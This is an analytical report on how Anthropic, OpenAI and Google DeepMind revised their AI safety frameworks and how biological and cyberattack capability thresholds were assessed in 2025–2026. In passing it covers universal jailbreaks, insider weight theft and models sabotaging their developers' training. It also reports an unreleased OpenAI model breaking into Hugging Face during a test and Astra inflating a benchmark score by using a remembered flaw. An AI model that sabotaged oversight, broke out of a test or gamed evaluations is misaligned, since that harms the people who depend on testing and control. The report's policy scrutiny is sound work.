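Under the new rule, Anthropic would run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other work done after the main training. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had led its teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. That was a good reason in 2024, but models now improve more in six months. If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/*d*) between assessments six months apart. That factor is 1.8 with METR's older doubling time of seven months for task length, and 3.2 with its recent doubling time of 3.6 months. To keep growth between assessments to a factor of 1.8, a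 developer would now have to go back to testing about every three months.

Task length is only a rough stand-in for dangerous ability. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. It also publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with each release.

Version 2.0 made a larger change to the tests. Instead of specifying evaluations in advance, as version 1.0 had, it required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or set off a false alarm. Given how quickly tests saturate, this was probably the right decision. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer.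 But outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published pass mark, and have to judge an argument that the company wrote.

Anthropic also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for ASL-3. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint", at which the company would test further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger so it would have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that the ability, at the level it first described, did not require ASL-3. This loosened the policy, but an honest developer could easily reach the same decision by studying the threat. The same version added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development.

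### The insider amendment of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones, meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It turned on its ASL-3 protections the same month.

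Anthropic defended the change by describing how it expected harm to occur. At the biological threshold, the worry was that many people would use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. At the research threshold, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stolen weights.

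The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. An employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't reverse that the way it can patch a jailbreak. The amendment therefore makes sense only if insider theft is far less likely than a lasting jailbreak, and Anthropic's changelog doesn't include an estimate of either. The timing also counts against the amendment. Anthropic published the exclusion in the month the standard took effect, so it looks more like a way to make the standard achievable than a considered view of the threat, although a company has good reason to reread a standard closely just before applying it.

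The policy has since addressed insiders again, at a higher threshold. Version 3.4 recommends that once AI can dramatically accelerate research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious employees with full access, including the chief executive, couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. This standard is only a recommendation, but Anthropic does plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

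### The end of the ASL ladder

Anthropic dismantled its system of safety levels in two steps. Version 2.1 of its policy dropped the promise to define the tests for the next level by the time the company developed models at the current one. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, so it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 3.0 stopped defining future safeguards by level.

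Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, point out that the old policy named an ASL-4 standard but never clearly defined it. Anthropic therefore abandoned a promise to have a detailed plan, rather than an existing plan.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy replaces lists of controls with a call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic found lists "overly rigid" for abilities that don't exist yet. It also concedes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Karnofsky had wanted a description clear enough to guide the design of a decisive test, and Anthropic has given up on that for now. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It would prefer to have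 third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under regulation that covers all the leading developers.

The policy now sets out two responses to each threshold, one that Anthropic plans whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends to the whole industry. For a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy proposals with governments. The industry recommendation is considerably stronger and would likely require security close to RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. The old policy committed Anthropic to this level of security, though with an escape clause.

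Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals didn't keep up. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and adds more if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend in principle on what other companies do, but when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the new policy leaves out the strong safeguards that the old one kept.

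Version 3.0 also changed which dangers the policy covers. It added high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates how a company trains or tests its successors. It split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" but were never a full category. Williams and Freund say the policy didn't explain these removals, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

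Anthropic's change to its definition of catastrophe fits that explanation. In 2023 the definition started at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, the wording in a footnote is "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack on hospitals or power grids could easily meet the 2023 definition but not the newer one. Narrowing a policy to the worst outcomes can be reasonable, and Anthropic says it handles other risks and legal duties in separate documents. But version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and less than two months after it took effect, OpenAI placed one of its own models at its highest cyber threshold.

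Anthropic offered more information in return for the promises it withdrew. Its Risk Reports have to assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are "not hard commitments". One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can drive work, but Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal to begin with, and it judged for itself whether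 it had succeeded.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

OpenAI's first framework, archived in AGORA as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing one only if every rating was high or below.

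The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the two lower levels. This mostly simplified the framework, because all the extra safeguards had begun at the upper two. To release a model, OpenAI no longer has to get its rating down to medium, but has to ensure that the risks of a High model are "sufficiently minimized". The new wording avoids false precision but gives the company more discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the document is vague about how sure OpenAI has to be and so "isn't much of a commitment". It adds that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If OpenAI set the cyber threshold too high, those safeguards would come too late as well.

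OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category attracted more attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said it dropped the category because the framework covered only severe harms of a particular kind, and persuasion didn't fit the criteria.

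Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but said OpenAI still had to do its part. He also put the question to o3, an OpenAI model. Its reply described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

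OpenAI's old Critical threshold for persuasion described an extraordinary ability, and a model that had it could do severe harm by almost any definition. OpenAI's reasons for dropping its persuasion thresholds are stronger for ordinary disinformation than for that danger. It could have kept the Critical threshold and dropped only the lower ones.

OpenAI left the new version unchanged for sixteen months, about as long as the first had lasted, then announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company took new precautions for two reasons. During a test, an unreleased model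 had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

OpenAI started rewriting its rules just as a model reached the top threshold, and that timing invites suspicion. But it applied the existing threshold without waiting for the new text, even though it considered that threshold out of date. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

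OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced its framework by early December, so the April 2025 version still defines High and Critical. On 18 November it did publish safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Capability thresholds leave a gap because a model can do damage before anyone has finished measuring it. These safeguards could fill that gap because they depend on a model's stage as well as its capabilities.

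It is less clear who will apply those definitions. The 2023 framework created a dedicated preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. If the report is right, OpenAI changed the decision-making part of its commitment without changing the policy's text.

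### Google DeepMind added thresholds

Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its policy. The second version recommended a security level for its thresholds, and the revisions of September 2025 and April 2026 both added new levels.

Thresholds are easier to add, though, when they carry fewer fixed obligations. A company that only recommends a level of security risks less by naming another danger than one that has promised to halt. Google DeepMind's record is therefore better evidence that companies can keep their lists of dangers current than that they will accept stricter duties.

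### Learning or erosion?

Williams and Freund make the best case for seeing these revisions as learning. They disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but later came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in exchange. They prefer the third, because a promise that a company won't keep gives outsiders false confidence. They also stress that version 3.0 didn't weaken any safeguards Anthropic already had.

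Williams and Freund also had reservations about Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. They thought it could easily have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the added openness.

Others think Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people relied on in making important decisions. The escape clause only partly answers this criticism. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and a clause in a footnote would be little comfort to someone who took a job there because of that impression.

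The record gives some support to both views. The move away from fixed tests looks like learning, because tests do go out of date. The demotion of the self-copying threshold and the clearer wording of version 3.1 also look like learning. Version 3.2 gave an outside body more power over the company, which is hard to explain as erosion. The insider amendment, the narrower definition of catastrophe and OpenAI's removal of persuasion look more like erosion, because each left the company with less to do and the company gave little or no explanation.

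The timing of Anthropic's changes gives critics grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the company was trying to escape a duty. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out the lower of its two research thresholds. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make an affirmative case about the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a higher one. A company that wanted to escape a duty would act at such a moment, but an honest one might well do the same, because companies usually discover that a threshold is badly designed when a model gets close to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's filings with the US securities regulator that Anthropic reworded the remaining research threshold in April and July, and still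 declared it met in November. The rewording therefore didn't let Anthropic avoid the threshold, if that was its purpose.

If companies changed their policies only because they had learned more, they would sometimes have found that they had asked too little of themselves and promised more expensive safeguards. They have rarely done so. The clearest exception came in March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes and said that it would require more than ASL-3. Eleven months later, version 3.0 made the stronger security a recommendation. The changes that lasted were mostly cheaper ones, such as reports, reviews and longer lists of dangers.

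This pattern doesn't prove bad faith. The first policies may simply have promised too much, because companies in 2023 didn't know what the safeguards would cost or whether rivals would match them. In that case, even an honest company would mostly weaken its commitments when correcting them. But the effect on anyone relying on the thresholds is the same. Companies have mostly kept the protections already in place when revising their policies, but not their promises about protections that nobody has built yet, which capability thresholds were supposed to secure.

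EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised another addition in its October roadmap, a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Anthropic reasons that rules meant to stop the release of dangerous models may not be enough without measures that address how fast research moves.

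## What happened when models reached the biological weapons thresholds?

In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it.

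Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, so the policy required the safeguards. The company reserved the right to remove them if later tests showed that the model was far enough below the threshold, but no test did. Nine months later, in its first Risk Report, Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether Opus 4 and its successors met the threshold, and it kept the protections on.

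Anthropic could act quickly because, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts, it had begun putting the standard in place even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. The classifiers are designed to stop users from extracting long chains of weapons-related help, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

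OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached similar positions that summer. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, OpenAI had concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold below its biological Critical Capability Level. Reaching the alert threshold called for closer testing and precautions, but it did not mean that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level.

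Within about three months, three companies responded to a biological threshold, though none declared that a model had crossed it. Their agreement is some evidence that the models had become more dangerous, but it is weaker than three independent findings would be because the companies relied on similar kinds of tests.

### What the tests found

In Anthropic's most informative early test, a controlled trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

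In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic compared models it kept under ASL-3 with weaker ones it kept under ASL-2. For most tests, it reported the highest score any model in the group achieved.

| Test | ASL-3 models | ASL-2 models | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) | 63% ± 13, or 2.53 times the control group | 42% ± 11, or 1.70 times | Control group 25%; Anthropic's ASL-3 line 2.8 times |
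| First long virology task | 0.89 | 0.76 | ASL-3 line 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.64 | ASL-3 line 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48% | 40% | Human experts 22% |
| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Above the human baseline on all four | Near it on three, far below on one | Human baseline |

The trial did not establish whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, though people sometimes cite it as proof that it did. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, for instance, describes the 2.53 figure as enough to trigger ASL-3, but Anthropic's line was 2.8 times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 percent, so the line was at 70 percent, and Opus 4's group scored 63. If the 13 points are a margin of error, the true score could have been on either side of the line. Everyone who used Opus 4 also made at least one critical mistake in their plan.

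The virology questions with images were even less useful for separating models that needed ASL-3 from those that didn't. Every model that Anthropic listed beat the experts, including Sonnet 3.7, which the company had judged not to need ASL-3. The experts answered questions in their own specialities, so their scores were not an easy baseline to beat. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, reported that Claude went from below this baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

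Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 over three days. They found a substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would still stop many people from succeeding. They found that Sonnet 4 improved somewhat on earlier models, but not enough to increase harm. The human tests therefore distinguished Opus 4 from the weaker model quite well, but couldn't establish how dangerous Opus 4 was.

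### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic later called this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had passed too many quick tests for the company to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high.

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it couldn't turn scores into an estimate of real danger. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that gives excellent written advice may add little danger. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that believing tacit knowledge is the main obstacle creates a false sense of security. One of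 its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

That case shows a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. But making explosives is different from growing a pathogen, and we can learn little from one success about how many people tried and failed. A better way to settle the disagreement is to put novices in a laboratory and see how far they get with a model's help.

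The long laboratory (wet-lab) trial that Anthropic supported was of this kind, but the company called the results ambiguous. Stronger models had come out by then, so even a clear negative result would have ruled out the danger only for older models, when attackers could already use newer ones. A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer, because if an old model gives dangerous help, a stronger one very probably does too. Slow trials can therefore still confirm a danger but are poor at ruling one out.

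The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. He isn't very worried by a number like that, since AI will speed up almost all intellectual work. He worries more about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do before. A ratio is a bad measure of that. The most alarming result would be that some people with a model can finish a task that nobody in the control group can, and in that case there is no ratio to calculate.

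Once the safeguards were in place, Anthropic also had less reason to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. It did not repeat the planning trial or the known-weapons red-teaming for Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026. It reserves the expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where the result can decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold when safeguards already keep risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing".

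That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it leaves Anthropic with the least human evidence about known weapons for the models most likely to be dangerous.

### A new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons designed to be worse than known ones. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but the test results were mixed. On questions about creative biological engineering, which Anthropic considers a weak signal, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 and people with PhDs scored 0.14. It also beat human experts on difficult problems involving biological data.

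The tests with human participants were more reassuring. In one, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for a difficult virological task, with an average of 5.6 critical failures per protocol. Anthropic considers 1.8 or more enough to rule out the ability. Experts who spent two days with the model found it a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, but it did not consistently produce new ideas and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

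Three months later, Anthropic rewrote the threshold. The comparison below shows the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and the May 2026 wording, which is still in force in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors create or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
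| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much it must cover | Not specified | The whole process, where the team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
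| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic described the change as a "clarification" and argued that its earlier reasons for judging models to be below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. They would also apply if the new threshold is harder to reach, so this doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

Critics noticed the change at once. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new threshold "strictly harder" and objects that the threshold treats a shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that matters. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* also considers the new threshold higher. It adds that Anthropic ran no new tests with human participants, although the threshold had changed and Opus 4.8 had beaten the stronger Claude Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests.

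The critics are right that the new threshold requires more ability, but "strictly harder" overstates the change. Anthropic lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, so a model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon that destructive would count now and might not have counted before. The fixed comparison with 2023 is also an improvement, because the baseline won't change as models improve.

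The new wording also makes it clearer what to test. An experiment could more easily show whether a team with the model can do without a particular kind of specialist than whether the model's help is "significant".

But the wording leaves out acceleration. A model could halve the time a team needs without replacing the team's specialist. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how much its models could speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. Such people seem to be interested in using them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling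 examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models.

State programmes can recruit scientists, so they may well want a model to speed up their work. The old wording fits that threat better, while the new wording fits the threat from a rich group that has capable young scientists but can't hire a leading one. Anthropic made the threshold clearer and harder to reach, but it could have kept a separate, lower threshold for acceleration.

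### Where models stood in August 2026

By summer, the difference between the two wordings mattered. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July as able to help with known weapons, but judged both to be below the novel-weapons threshold. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports, citing the August Risk Report, that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The February wording set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help", so under that wording Anthropic would have found it much harder to say in August that its models were below the threshold.

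The rewording probably saved Anthropic little work. The company appears to have started extending its protections to more uses, a step it plans for the novel-weapons threshold, without declaring that a model had crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz describes the biology classifiers on Mythos 5 as "draconian", and gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards for both weapons thresholds despite its verdict on the novel-weapons threshold.

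Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would also have been more awkward because Anthropic would have had to explain why it was running the model with weaker security than it recommends. It has promised to discuss in its Risk Reports any gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. At this threshold, those recommendations include security against states. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's security in August was still at ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by states.

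Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, as Webull reported. The "low" rating covers a wide range of estimates. For a novel-weapons catastrophe, Mowshowitz gives the company's estimates as a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates he cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, match that calculation if there are about ten such actors.

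The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, because states have run secret weapons programmes and dangerous pathogens have escaped by accident. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the models help, which the tests have failed to establish.

There has also been little independent checking. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this later model is probably below the novel-weapons threshold. But the verdict rested mostly on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, although it had arranged outside reviews of other risks.

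### The filters that were off

The August report also showed that Anthropic had not fully implemented the safeguards it announced in May 2025. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker interested in known weapons.

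When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another Claude model to search what people had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

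It did raise its estimate of the past risk from known weapons. In February it had rated that risk "very low but not negligible", without considering these platforms. It now rates the risk as low, and thinks other gaps are more likely than it did before. Nobody noticed this gap for almost a year, which shows that even when a threshold triggers a safeguard, somebody still has to check that the safeguard is running everywhere.

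### Did acting under doubt make the threshold stronger or weaker?

Anthropic's decision in 2025 is good evidence that a threshold can work inside a company. Anthropic had a deadline, built the protections before it was sure it needed them, and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. Waiting for proof would have meant offering a possibly dangerous model to the public while a slow trial ran. By February 2026, Anthropic had found no publicly known jailbreak that worked across all the dangerous biology questions, even though more than 100 outside hackers a month were looking for weaknesses and could earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The filters seem to have made misuse much harder wherever they were on.

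Acting despite the uncertainty made sense partly because the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable, according to Anthropic, which warned that this might not be true at higher levels.

The threshold had much less effect outside Anthropic. The company could only tell rivals and governments that it had taken precautions against a danger it couldn't demonstrate, and a sceptical government could fairly reply that the precautions were evidence only of Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's example did have some influence, since some rivals added similar classifiers.

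Anthropic has also begun to draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. In 2025, it acted as if its model had crossed the threshold for known weapons because it couldn't show otherwise. In 2026, it has reported substantial uncertainty about novel weapons but concluded that its models have not crossed that threshold. gentic.news argues that hard-to-measure thresholds are biased towards this conclusion, because a developer can always say that the evidence falls short. Anthropic still added safeguards, which matter most for preventing an attack, but it told other developers and governments that its models had not reached the threshold.

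## What happened when a model reached the top cyberattack threshold?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the top level of the company's scale, for cyberattack. No company had made such a definite statement about a biological threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI could be definite because cybersecurity testers can run something close to a real attack. They can have a model attack a copy of real software in a laboratory, check whether the attack works, and report the flaws to the software's makers. A successful attack proves that the model has the ability, whereas people can still disagree about what a novice could do with the answers from a model that scores well on a virology quiz.

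### Six months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that in each one the attackers had to find advanced ways to exploit software flaws, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice.

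OpenAI had one test for each of the three skills. A model had to pass all three to be rated High, but passing them did not prove that it deserved the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to pass them all. OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating, so it switched on the safeguards.

The difference from the previous model may have been tiny. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known kinds of flaws. It scored 87 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three extra successes in 102 attempts. If the rating depended on that test, chance could easily have decided which model was the first to be rated High.

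Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'", but in the system card published the same day, OpenAI said it could not be certain the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August, 183 days later, that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Another 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had. By then, the company had also retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text, because models were scoring at or near the maximum.

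This happened sooner than OpenAI had planned for. When it defined the threshold in April 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when it released Astra. It had also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards the model would need. But it worked out many of those requirements in the weeks around the first warning, when the model was already running, even though thresholds were supposed to ensure that this work was done beforehand.

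### Did the evidence fit the definition?

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is a way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra met, but its summary of the finding closely follows the first.

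Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but this was the least useful result. The benchmark tests how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into an attack, whereas the first condition concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered from the same old software. A model gets full credit if any of five attempts takes complete control, so one with a good memory for old flaws can do very well.

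OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is better evidence than any success rate because Astra can't have memorised them. Later models can learn the 20 flaws from their training data, so OpenAI will probably have to rebuild the test for each generation.

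The company relied most on tests that its own experts led. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to break into each. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

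OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security laboratory, which ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

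| What the definition requires | What testers found | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Two in the fresh set, several in the browser and operating system, more in Irregular's tests | Good |
| Working exploits | Complete attacks on the browser and operating system | Good |
| No human help | Experts gave no hints, though they did ask for the second browser attack | Good |
| All severity levels | Some severe flaws, but no breakdown by severity | Partial |
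| Many hardened, critical systems | One browser and one operating system at OpenAI; no fully hardened target at Irregular | Weakest |
| Or: new attack strategies from a goal alone | Nine of ten long attack scenarios solved at least once, but no reported campaign against a hardened target | Weak |

Whether Astra met the first condition depends on the meaning of "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI's framework doesn't define. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have cited Irregular's result to argue that Astra hadn't reached it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though this delayed parts of the model's development and its release. That was the right decision, because Astra had completed attacks on two well-defended pieces of software without hints from the experts supervising it. This is close enough to the definition that disputing the word "many" would have looked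 like an excuse.

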